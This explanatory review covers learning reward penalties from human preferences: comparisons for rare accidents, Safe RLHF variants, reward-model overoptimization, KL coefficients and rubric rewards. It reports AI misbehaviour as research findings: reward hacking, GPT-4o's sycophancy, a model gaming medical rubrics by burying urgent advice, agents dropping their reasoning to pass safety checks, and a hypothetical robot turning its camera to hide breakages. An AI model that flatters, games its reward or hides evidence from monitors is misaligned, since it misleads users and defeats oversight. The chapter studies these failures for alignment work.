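The test was simple, in that both drones could observe their height directly and had the statistics of the wind, and their objective left out the curiosity term that active inference usually includes. When van de Laar and colleagues added a preference for gentle control, the drone moved more smoothly but spent longer outside the safe region. The designer also had to choose the safe height and the 1% limit, as the shop's owner does with a constrained objective.

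## Whether comparisons can show how bad a rare accident is

When accidents happen by chance, a judge's choices between pairs of runs contain little information about how large the accident penalty should be. The judge only has to pick the better run, whereas preference distributions and explicit limits both require somebody to supply numbers about accidents.

### What one comparison reveals

Suppose a judge watches two recordings of the delivery robot, one where it takes the long route and breaks nothing, and one where it takes the short route and breaks the shelf. The first run is worth 10 points and the second 14 − c, so preferring the first shows only that c is greater than 4. The robot will avoid the short route only if c is greater than 40.

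The judge's choice doesn't depend on how likely the accident was, because in the recording it has already happened. If the short route saves four steps and causes an accident with probability p, the penalty has to exceed 4/p for the robot to avoid that route. That is 400 for a 1% chance and 4 million for a one-in-a-million chance, but in both cases the comparison shows only that the penalty should be above 4.

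Comparisons could reveal more if judges are inconsistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of one point of reward, the probability that a judge prefers the run with the breakage is σ(4 − c).

| True penalty c | Best route | Chance that a judge prefers the breakage | Chance that 100 judgements all favour the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Short | 1 in 400 | 78% |
| 20 | Short | 1 in 9 million | 99.999% |
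| 40 | Tie | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁵ | Practically 100% |

A hundred judgements therefore cannot reliably distinguish a penalty of 10 from one of 40. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one contrary choice, the shop would need about 1,200 judgements if the penalty were 10 and 27 million if it were 20. Even then, the contrary choice would probably be a random error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, which would produce a contrary choice in 5% of comparisons whatever the penalty.

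If every judge prefers the clean run, a larger penalty c always fits the data slightly better, so no particular value is favoured. The learned penalty then depends on when training stops. Simple gradient descent starting at c = 4 with a step size of 0.1 reaches only about 13 after 100,000 steps, because the remaining error is tiny. Another training algorithm might stop at 8 or 80, and either value would fit the judges' choices almost perfectly.

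### Comparing batches of runs

To test the threshold directly, the judge can compare ten short runs, one of which breaks the shelf, with ten clean long runs. The short runs are worth 140 − c points in total and the long runs 100, so the judge should prefer the long runs only if the penalty c is greater than 40. With the same noise as before, a judge whose true penalty is 30 would choose the long runs about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one whose penalty is 50 would almost always choose them.

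Judging twenty runs at once is harder, so the noise may be larger. If it were ten times as large, the first judge would choose the long runs 27% of the time and the second 73%. About a dozen answers would usually be enough to tell the two judges apart.

The designer could also compare a six-step run that breaks the shelf with a clean run that takes 46 steps. The slow run is worth 20 − 46 = −26 points, so the judge should prefer it only if c is above 40. Both questions work because their two options are about equally good when c is at the threshold.

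To write either question, the designer must already know that the short route breaks the shelf 10% of the time. If the accident were a one-in-a-million injury, the batch would need a million runs. Nobody could watch that many, so the designer would have to describe the choice in words, as four million saved steps against one injured child. The judge would then be setting the penalty almost as directly as if asked for a number.

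### Separate judgements of safety

Recent studies mostly still have people compare single runs, but collect judgements about safety separately. The usual starting point is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024. As Gong and colleagues describe it, people compare a language model's answers once for quality and once for harm, and also label each answer safe or unsafe. One model learns a reward from these judgements and another learns a cost. The language model then maximises the reward while keeping the cost within a limit. A rater who finds an answer helpful but dangerous can record both opinions without weighing one against the other.

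A safety label can be treated as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. If the imaginary run has a learned cost of zero and the run the rater sees has a cost of C, the predicted chance that the rater calls it safe is σ(−C). The training algorithm then keeps the average learned cost at or below zero, usually with the Lagrangian method.

This gives the right ranking but can give the wrong limit. Suppose the cost model assigns −5 to a clean delivery and +5 to a broken shelf. It then predicts each safety label with 99.3% confidence. If the delivery robot always took the short route, breaking the shelf on 10% of deliveries, its average cost would be 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 5 = −4, which is below the limit of zero. The robot could break the shelf on half its deliveries before the average reached zero. To allow breakages on at most 1% of deliveries, the model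 would have to make the cost of a breakage 99 times as large in magnitude as that of a clean delivery, such as +495 and −5. Both pairs of costs fit the safety labels almost equally well.

### When the learned cost is too low

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) describes a similar problem in simulated robots. One collision often leads to others, so a few runs have very high costs. The Bradley–Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric distribution of costs, so it underestimates the costs of these runs and therefore the average cost. The agent can then satisfy the learned limit while exceeding the true one.

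Their solution is a "dead zone" above the limit. Training pushes the cost of an unsafe run above a margin δ instead of just above zero, which raises the average cost of risky behaviour. A second addition to the training objective favours costs that are more spread out, because nearly equal costs give the agent little to learn from.

The researchers tested this on six simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium. A program with access to the true costs and the limit answered 20,000 queries per task, comparing runs and labelling each run safe or unsafe. The table gives the return and then the cost for the three navigation tasks, where each collision adds 1 to the cost and a run lasts 1,000 steps.

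| Task and cost limit | Agent with the true costs | Safe RLHF, adapted for robots | RLSF | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 | 23.4 / 18.5 |
| Push a box, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 | 3.2 / 34.9 |
| Press a button, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 |

The adapted version of Safe RLHF exceeded the limit by 20% to 35% on these tasks, and also exceeded it on two of the three walking and running tasks. The new method stayed within all six limits. It earned almost as much reward as the agent with the true costs on two navigation tasks, but a third less when pushing a box and about a tenth less on the walking and running tasks.

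A cost model can classify runs more accurately than another and still give a worse limit. On the button task, the Safe RLHF version correctly classified 82% of runs as safe or unsafe, compared with 80% for the new method. But the Safe RLHF agent exceeded the limit by 27%, while the new method's agent stayed within it.

The dead zone also has to be set. In the goal and box tasks, a margin of 1 worked best, while 0.1 was too small and 2 made the agent overcautious. Later in training, the method adjusts the margin until the model labels the same share of runs unsafe as the raters do. This would not help the delivery robot, because a model that detects every breakage already matches the raters' share. With a margin of 1, the costs would be about −5 and +6, which still allows breakages on 45% of deliveries. The method probably works better in Safety Gymnasium because a run there can have many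 collisions, and the limit is somewhere in the middle of the range.

Li and colleagues also used human labels in a small language-model experiment, training a one-billion-parameter model on the Safe RLHF dataset and using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the answers. Their method won 82% of the harmlessness comparisons and Safe RLHF won 77%. Nobody has a true cost function for harmful text, so this experiment cannot show how much either method lost by learning the cost from labels.

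#### A learned cost with a stated limit

RLSF, which Reddy Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri published in 2024, learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each step and takes the cost limit as given. In Li and colleagues' tests, it was safe but earned very little reward. On the goal task, its model estimated a cost of about 90 per run when the true cost was 8, so the agent avoided harmless behaviour. A likely reason for the overestimate is that the raters judged long stretches of behaviour. When a run of 1,000 steps is labelled unsafe, the label doesn't show which steps made it unsafe.

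Li and colleagues note that RLSF performs worse with longer recordings, and its inventors used feedback on individual states for harder tasks. Li and colleagues' results may therefore understate what RLSF can do with more detailed labels. RLSF's division of labour would suit the shop, because a cost of 1 for each breakage gives the owner's 1% limit a clear meaning, and raters would only have to teach the model to recognise a broken shelf.

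### Human judgements of driving

Gong and colleagues collected human labels for two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Labellers answered three kinds of question about pairs of clips, in separate sessions so that one answer would not influence another. They chose the clip that did the task better, labelled each clip safe or unsafe, and chose the better clip overall, considering both progress and safety.

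This makes it possible to test whether a separate safety question helps. One policy learned only from the overall choices, and another learned from the task choices and safety labels. Human evaluators then watched the policies drive without knowing which was which.

| Training method | Safe runs, intersection | Safe runs, U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Overall choices only | 80% | 73% |
| Safe RLHF, adapted for driving | 70% | 55% |
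| Task choices and safety labels, Gong and colleagues' method | 87% | 83% |

The evaluators also thought the policy with separate safety labels did the task best. But each percentage comes from about 30 runs, so the difference between 80% and 87% at the intersection is two runs. Even the best policy drove unsafely about one time in seven. The researchers had no agent with the true costs for comparison. They had used several cost functions to produce varied driving for the clips, but treated none as the true measure of safety.

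The Safe RLHF version may have done worst because it first learns a reward model and a cost model, then trains a policy on both. Gong and colleagues argue that small errors in the two models add up over a long series of actions. Their method skips both models and trains the policy directly on the choices and labels.

They also ran 38 simulated tasks in which a program supplied 10,000 comparisons and the safety labels. Some agents in these tests learned from the true rewards or costs. Reward is scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the recorded data.

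| Agent | Information used | Tasks within the cost limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues' method | Comparisons and safety labels | 31 of 38 | 0.30 |
| Safe RLHF, adapted | Comparisons and safety labels | 12 of 38 | 0.37 |
| Constrained agent | True rewards and costs | 21 of 38 | 0.53 |
| Agent that copies safe runs | True costs | 31 of 38 | 0.33 |

The new method stayed within the limit more often than the constrained agent but earned little more than half as much reward. It did about as well as an agent that copied the runs a true cost function had marked as safe. The method is useful if no cost function exists and people can supply labels of similar quality.

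When the researchers flipped 20% of the safety labels in a task that involved flying a drone in a circle, the average cost rose from 0.72 to 1.2 times the limit. At that error rate, the agent stayed within the limit in three other tasks, but it exceeded it in one of them when 30% of the labels were wrong.

### Safety in a crowd's preferences

People may reveal what they consider safe even when nobody asks them about safety. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider a crowd whose members want different things but all dislike the same dangers. For example, some of the shop's customers might want the robot to hurry and others to move slowly, but none want broken glass.

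They prove that if every user's penalty for danger is large enough, a reward model with unlimited data will rank every safe run above every unsafe one. They conclude that a policy optimal under the learned reward will be safe whenever safety is possible. This conclusion holds if the agent can choose exactly what happens, but fails if accidents happen by chance. Suppose the crowd's true penalty for a breakage is 1,000 and the delivery robot learns a penalty of 10. The learned reward still ranks both clean runs above the breakage. But the short route is worth 13 points on average (14 minus an average penalty of 1) and the long route is worth 10, so the robot takes the short route and risks breaking the glass.

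The simplest way to use the crowd's preferences would be to add the learned reward to the reward for a new task. Somebody would still have to choose its weight, which is the same problem as choosing a penalty coefficient. The learned reward also includes the crowd's other preferences. If most of the customers wanted a slow robot, the learned reward would make the robot slower in every new task.

Lin and Brown instead learn a set of skills from the comparisons, each reflecting what some users want. For a new task, the agent can choose only among these skills, and it earns only the task reward. If all the skills avoid the glass, the agent should too.

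The tests of this method used six simulated tasks and no human raters. A program compared clips on behalf of users who had different goals but the same built-in safety penalty. The two versions of the method earned 92% and 93% as much reward as an agent that had the true safety signal. They committed 2% and 3% as many violations as an agent trained on the task alone, compared with 1% for the agent with the true signal. The gap in violations was widest in a task where a robot had to reach a target without entering hazardous areas, with figures of 7% and 17%, compared with 4%.

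Results were better still when the simulated raters compared clips on safety alone. An agent that added the learned safety reward to the task reward then earned 104% of the reference reward, with violations of 1%. With the mixed comparisons and equal weights, the same approach earned 82%, with violations of 5%. Asking about safety separately can therefore avoid much of the difficulty of disentangling it from people's other wishes.

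### Reasons for a choice

A judge can also explain why one clip is better than another. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) use these explanations to give safety more weight in a car-racing game. They trained a simulator on recordings of 600 drives, in some of which the car left the road. A person then drove in the simulator for about five minutes and left the road on purpose, which provided clips of unsafe driving.

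The main labeller answered up to three questions about each of 500 pairs of clips:

1. Is the first clip safe?
2. Is the second clip safe?
3. If both are safe, which do you prefer?

If only one clip was safe, it won automatically. If both were unsafe, the pair counted as a tie, so the reward model didn't learn from it whether a long drive across the grass is worse than one wheel over the edge.

The training targets were a 100% chance of preferring a safe clip to an unsafe one, but only a 75% chance of preferring the better of two safe clips. These targets work like hand-written coefficients. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% preference corresponds to a difference of ln 3 ≈ 1.1 in total reward. No finite difference gives a 100% preference, so training keeps increasing the difference in reward between the safe and unsafe clips.

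If the delivery robot learned this way, the four steps it saves on the short route would be worth 1.1 points. A breakage penalty of 40 steps would make the broken run worse than the long one by 36 steps, or 9.9 points, so the target for that comparison would have to be 99.995%. Even a target of 99% would produce a penalty of only about 21 steps, and the robot would take the short route.

The car learned to drive carefully. To check the results, Kazantzidis and colleagues trained it again on a second labeller's answers. The retrained car stayed on the road in every test drive and averaged a return of about 2,100. An agent trained on the game's true reward earned about 2,800 but sometimes drove on the grass, because that reward gives 10 points for each new piece of road and subtracts only 1 for leaving it. It also spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training. Cars trained on plain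 comparisons left the road significantly more often than the car trained with safety questions.

In a harder version with potholes and other cars, each danger had its own target. Lowering the target for potholes from 100% to 95% made the car stay on the road almost all the time but hit more potholes. Lowering the target for grass had the opposite effect. A much lower target for collisions also made the car hit more potholes, because other cars knocked it into them. The targets still interacted, even though the designers had replaced penalty coefficients with percentages.

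The method depends on accurate answers about safety. It worked reasonably well when up to 10% of the answers to pairs with an unsafe clip were wrong, but failed above 15%. Real labellers may be accurate enough in a simple game. When two labellers both gave an answer, they disagreed on only 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip, compared with 23% of pairs in which both clips were safe.

### What people still provide

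Feedback can replace the part of a penalty that detects harm. Labellers judged the drivers without a formula for a dangerous lane change, and the racing car without defining the edge of the road. For the delivery robot, raters could teach a model to recognise cracked glass, a toppled shelf or a frightened customer, all of which are hard to describe in code.

Comparisons are less able to set the limit on accidents. In the simulated experiments, a program could count 21 collisions and label the run unsafe because the researchers had set the limit at 20. A person watching the same run would have to count too, or judge by feel. If raters judge by feel, the limit depends on what they understand by "safe", which may not be written down anywhere. A shop's owner could set the limit at accidents in 1% of deliveries, but a rater can't tell from a recording of one delivery whether the rate is above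 1%.

Other settings also affect how cautious the agent becomes. Gong and colleagues set a minimum for how confidently the policy must fit the safety labels. In the drone task, raising this minimum from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the average cost from 2.21 to 0.72 times the limit. The labels were the same, so the extra caution came from the designers' choice of minimum.

Someone also has to supply examples of dangerous behavior. Li and colleagues took most of their recordings from an agent trained on the true costs, but a project that needed to learn those costs would not have such an agent. Gong and colleagues recorded driving policies trained with various cost functions. Unsafe clips are useful even when people prefer them for their speed. When the researchers removed pairs in which the preferred clip or both clips were unsafe, the average cost on eight tasks rose from 0.81 to 1.77 times the limit,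 and the agents earned far less reward.

None of these experiments tested rare accidents. The limit allowed 20 collisions in 1,000 steps, so the recordings contained plenty. If an accident happened on one run in a million, 20,000 pairs of recorded runs would have a 96% chance of containing no example. The shop could stage the accident with a dummy, and raters would recognise it as terrible. But they would still need to know how often the robot was likely to cause it to judge whether the short route was worth the risk.

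## Which hand-written terms remain when language models are trained on preferences

Language models are the largest test of whether learned preferences can replace hand-written penalties. They are also one of the easier tests, because a developer can show raters a dangerous answer without hurting anyone, whereas filming an accident in a shop would mean breaking a shelf. Yet the training recipes that the AI companies DeepSeek and Mistral published in 2025 and 2026 still contain hand-chosen terms and coefficients. Few of these terms describe harms, and several are there because a learned reward stops working when a model is trained too heavily on it.

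### Training too hard on a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the gold model) instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against a smaller reward model (the proxy) and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

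They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score follows

best-of-n: d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

The number a measures how fast quality improves at first, and b measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. Picking the best of 150 answers gives d = 2 and a gain of 1 point, which is the peak. Picking the best of 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gain of only 0.75, so the extra search makes the answers worse.

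Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall in true quality on their own. If the proxy's score were true quality plus normally distributed noise of the same variance, half of any gain in the score would come from noise, but true quality would still rise. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must have another cause. For example, the proxy's errors may be larger on answers that the starting model would hardly ever have written.

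Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

Methods without a separate reward model are also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods well, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of true quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that quality can begin to decline before the model has gone through the training data once. When there is a separate reward model, developers can slow the decline by retraining it on fresh feedback, but each round helps less than the one before.

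#### How far the data can support training

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the average gain cannot exceed

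σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, K or the logarithm, sets the ceiling. The logarithm appears because comparisons carry information only about the answers in them, and the best answer in a large sample is only slightly better than the best in a smaller one.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, which grows by only 40% over that range. The rule also implies that ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The experiments selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a language model, and no human judged the results, so the rule may not hold exactly in practice.

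#### Accurate judges that train worse models

A more accurate reward model can be worse to train on. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used language models as judges of short stories. On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with a gold model more often than judges that answered at once. But when the judges supplied the reward for training other models, the ones that answered at once led to higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings.

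In one of these comparisons, training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. A language model that learned from this judge climbed to 803 points on a chess-style rating scale, then dropped to 501 by step 460. A model that learned from the untrained judge was rated 542 at the same step.

Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge with different algorithms, so the reasoning itself may not explain the result. Their gold model learned from Reddit votes, and a small follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. If the result holds more widely, though, developers cannot choose a reward model by its test-set accuracy. They have to train a model with it and examine that model's outputs, much as designers of hand-written rewards do.

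### The KL coefficient

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective is the usual protection. A program calculates the divergence from the starting model, but a person chooses the coefficient β that weights it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that human ratings were poor with β at 0 and at 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

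If training makes an answer 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty on that answer is β × ln 1,000, or about 6.9β. This is 14 points when β = 2, 0.14 when β = 0.02 and 0.007 when β = 0.001. Whether 0.14 is large depends on the scale of the other rewards, as with the penalty for broken glass.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a model trained to reason at length, uses β = 0.001. The model's developers also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the model changes, but the model can still change a lot over thousands of steps.

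Other developers weaken the penalty or drop it. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, removes it because the model moved far from its starting point anyway and keeping a copy of the original used too much computing power. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) sets the penalty's strength separately for each subject and finds that a weak penalty or none can improve results in mathematics. This is probably because a program can check mathematical answers, so there is no learned reward to exploit.

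*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without the penalty, nothing in the objective refers to the original model, so training may erase abilities the model already had.

How much the penalty protects is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early. It kept the model at a smaller divergence but did not improve true quality at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), models trained without the penalty did better after enough training, and the scores of models trained with it got worse on some criteria over time.

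The penalty applies to any change in the delivery robot's behavior, good or bad, and its coefficient, β, contains no information about glass. Suppose the robot starts out taking the short route on 99% of trips. Switching completely to the long route would incur a penalty of 4.6β. A robot that started with the opposite habit would incur the same penalty for switching completely to the short route.

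DeepSeek-R1's developers limited the learned preference reward to the final 400 of 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use led to reward hacking. In one run, the learned helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. They avoided learned rewards for reasoning problems.

### Length, format and language

Magistral's reward shows how small the other hand-written terms can be. Mistral trained the model on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. A correctly formatted answer gets 0.1, and a correct solution adds 0.9. Staying in one language adds another 0.1, and a response close to the length limit loses up to 0.1.

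DeepSeek-R1 combines hand-written terms with learned rewards for general questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a length penalty and a language reward for reasoning and agent tasks.

Papers provide some of the comparisons needed to judge hand-written terms. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) varied the strength of a length penalty, and *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a mathematics model with and without one. *CLR-voyance* (2026) describes the reward for a model that supports hospital doctors.

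| Term | Failure it addresses | Example | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for long answers | Answers grow during training or hit the length limit | *Magistral*: up to −0.1 near the limit | *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*: a strength of 1.0 shortened answers but limited improvement, while 0.33 kept most of the gains |
| Penalty for short answers | Answers shrink until they are no longer useful | *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*: apparently applies below a length of 200 | Best validation accuracy 4.7% higher with the penalty |
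| Repetition penalty | The model repeats the same phrases | *CLR-voyance*: up to −1, based on repeated three-word sequences | Optional, and absent from the standard reward for two of the models |
| Format reward | A program cannot find the answer to check it | *Magistral*: 0.1 | A badly formatted answer scores 0 even if it is right |
| Language reward | Reasoning switches between languages | *DeepSeek-R1*: share of words in the intended language | Language stayed consistent, with similar results in mathematics and slightly worse ones in coding |

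The language reward is clearly a human preference written by hand. Magistral's early versions mixed English, Chinese and Russian, and the text still made sense. A program that checks only the final answer would not penalize this mixing. DeepSeek's developers accepted slightly weaker coding so that people could read the reasoning.

Setting a length penalty is partly a product decision. No single value is correct, because users want quick replies to some questions and long reasoning on others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three levels of reasoning effort, each trained with its own length penalty. For an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons for longer, the developers reduced the penalty.

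A length term doesn't prevent over-optimisation of a learned reward. In the 2024 study of methods without a separate reward model, correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence, but over-optimisation continued and may have worsened. DeepSeek-R1's developers also dealt with length in the data, by keeping the preferred and rejected answers in their comparisons about equally long overall. Otherwise the reward model might have learned to favour longer answers.

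### Safety labels and written rubrics

Safety in DeepSeek-R1 comes mainly from labelled examples. The developers collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines, and trained a reward model on the labels. For helpfulness, they used 66,000 comparisons judged by an earlier DeepSeek model. Each general prompt belongs to either the safety set or the helpfulness set and receives only that set's reward. This differs from Safe RLHF, which applies a reward and a cost limit to the same answer.

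Since then, DeepSeek has moved towards written criteria. For general tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 has a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a checklist specific to the prompt. In DeepSeek-V4, the model being trained also judges answers using rubrics, replacing the usual reward model that outputs a single number. It is trained to judge as well as to answer.

A typical rubric reward has the same structure as a hand-written reward with penalties. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for something the answer should avoid, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rubrics for medical questions. The model's score on that kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

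When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria. In another case, the advice to call emergency services came after 2,000 characters of other material.

The researchers traced this to the sum. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed:

- Naming a medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points.
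- Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9.
- Adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3.

For comparison, rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about 1 point. A model could therefore omit the crucial advice, mention a few extra items and get a higher reward.

Shortening the answers by 42% did not change their reduced score on the physicians' criteria, and a stronger KL penalty restored the score only when the model stopped learning. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group, recovered a third of the drop in score.

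The full method also adds a "failure clause" to each group, such as a delay to urgent care. An answer that triggers the clause loses the group's points, whatever else it contains. With both changes, the model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the rubric. This was better than the ordinary rubric reward on both measures, but still far below the untrained model's 54.1 on the physicians' criteria. An AI judge applied all the criteria, including those the physicians wrote. The failure did not extend to creative writing, where judges without a rubric preferred the trained model.

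A failure clause works more like a ban than a penalty, because nothing else in its group can offset it. Someone still has to think of the failure, though here a language model drafts the clauses, and rubric writers can overlook one just as designers of hand-written penalties can. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rubrics seldom check for failures. In the collections it examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or avoiding something undesirable. A model can satisfy many of the criteria that reward content by listing facts and adding standard disclaimers.

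### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding a new preference signal to a reward that already works can make a model behave worse. On 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

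The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found such ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes, including updates to memory and the use of fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

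For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while user ratings give the flattering answer 3 points more. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. At a weight of 0.4, it loses by 0.2, and the model learns to flatter even though the main reward is unchanged. OpenAI's account does not give the actual weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

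Testing before the release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations and a small user trial both gave good results. The trial's measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used, so flattery could improve both the training score and the test result. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch.

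By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. Afterwards it committed to adding sycophancy tests, giving hands-on testing more weight, and treating behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch even when the measurements look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

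*gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, who welcomed the explanation but considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still regarded the ratings as useful, but said that they needed a counterweight and that it had weakened the existing one. Choosing the strength of that counterweight is the same kind of decision as setting a penalty coefficient.

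### Penalties that hide the problem

A penalty can also teach a model to avoid being caught. Suppose the delivery robot loses 50 points for each breakage its camera records. If the camera records every breakage, the short route is worth 14 − 0.1 × 50 = 9 points, and the robot takes the long route for 10. But if the robot can turn the camera so that it records only one breakage in five, doing so raises the value of the short route to 13 points, so the robot turns the camera and takes the short route.

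The designer would see breakages on 2% of trips, when the real rate was 10%. Doubling the penalty to 100 would not help, because the short route with the camera turned away would still be worth 12 points. Only a penalty above 200 would make the long route best again.

Language models can also earn reward without doing the intended task. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), researchers rewarded a model only for avoiding claims that its sources did not support. Within a few training steps its answers became much shorter, because short answers contain few unsupported claims. The researchers then added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. When they rewarded another version only for covering the points in a rubric, coverage rose sharply but the answers stopped matching the sources.

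*RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents on safety rubrics, addresses a more worrying shortcut, in which an agent may leave out its written reasoning to satisfy the safety requirements. This removes the evidence of a bad plan, whether or not the agent's behaviour has improved. The researchers subtract 0.6 points when the reasoning is empty, and give a run that never finishes a fixed score of −0.5. The first penalty stops the crudest form of hiding, but it checks only whether the reasoning is there, so an agent could avoid it by writing a few harmless sentences.

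Training can also teach a model to exploit the habits of a particular judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared a judge from the same model family as the training judge with one from another family. The share of the physicians' criteria on which the related judge passed an answer and the other judge failed it rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterwards. A developer who relied on the related judge would have underestimated the damage. Bista recommends testing the finished model with fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests, so that the final check doesn't depend on the reward model alone.

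### How much hand-writing is left

Defenders of learned preferences can reply that these terms take far less work than a full hand-written reward. Magistral's terms for format, length and language are a few small numbers that apply to every problem in its training set. The walking robots described earlier needed around a dozen reward terms, and some needed new values when the hardware changed. A KL coefficient is a single number, and it works without anyone having to list possible failures.

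The case for replacing hand-written penalties with learned preferences is strongest for harms that people can recognise in text. DeepSeek's safety reward model learned from labelled examples, so nobody had to write a formula for each kind of dangerous answer. DeepSeek-V4's developers say their newer approach performs better with only a small set of human annotations, because the model applies its own reasoning when it judges.

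The number of terms in the final formula understates how much is written by hand. When every prompt has its own rubric, the number of criteria and weights grows with the number of prompts, even if a language model writes most of them. DeepSeek-V4 also combines more than ten separately trained specialist models into one. The final model learns to match all of them by minimising a weighted sum of KL divergences, and the developers typically set each weight according to how important they consider the specialist.

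Even a simple term can fail unnoticed. Raychev and colleagues gave their reasoning judges a bonus for reaching the correct verdict with the two stories in either order. The bonus doubled the reward for every correct verdict in a group, but the training algorithm rescales the rewards in each group by their spread, which cancelled the doubling. The judges became more accurate anyway, so no one could tell from the results alone that the bonus had done nothing.

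## How much human work each approach takes

The number of terms in a reward formula doesn't reflect most of the work behind it. People also run training to test coefficients, label behaviour, explain the task to the labellers and check the finished agent. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, define "specification cost" as human time and mental effort, and weigh it against how closely the resulting model agrees with the person's choices. Judging approaches by time and effort alone would favour careless ones, since a designer can write c = 20 for the delivery robot in five seconds and get a robot that breaks the shelf on one trip in ten.

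Few people record this work. Knox learned by email how researchers had designed the rewards in eight driving papers, and all had used trial and error. Nine of the ten papers examined closely left out details of the problem, which emerged only through such correspondence. Published papers are therefore a poor guide to how many rewards researchers tried and discarded.

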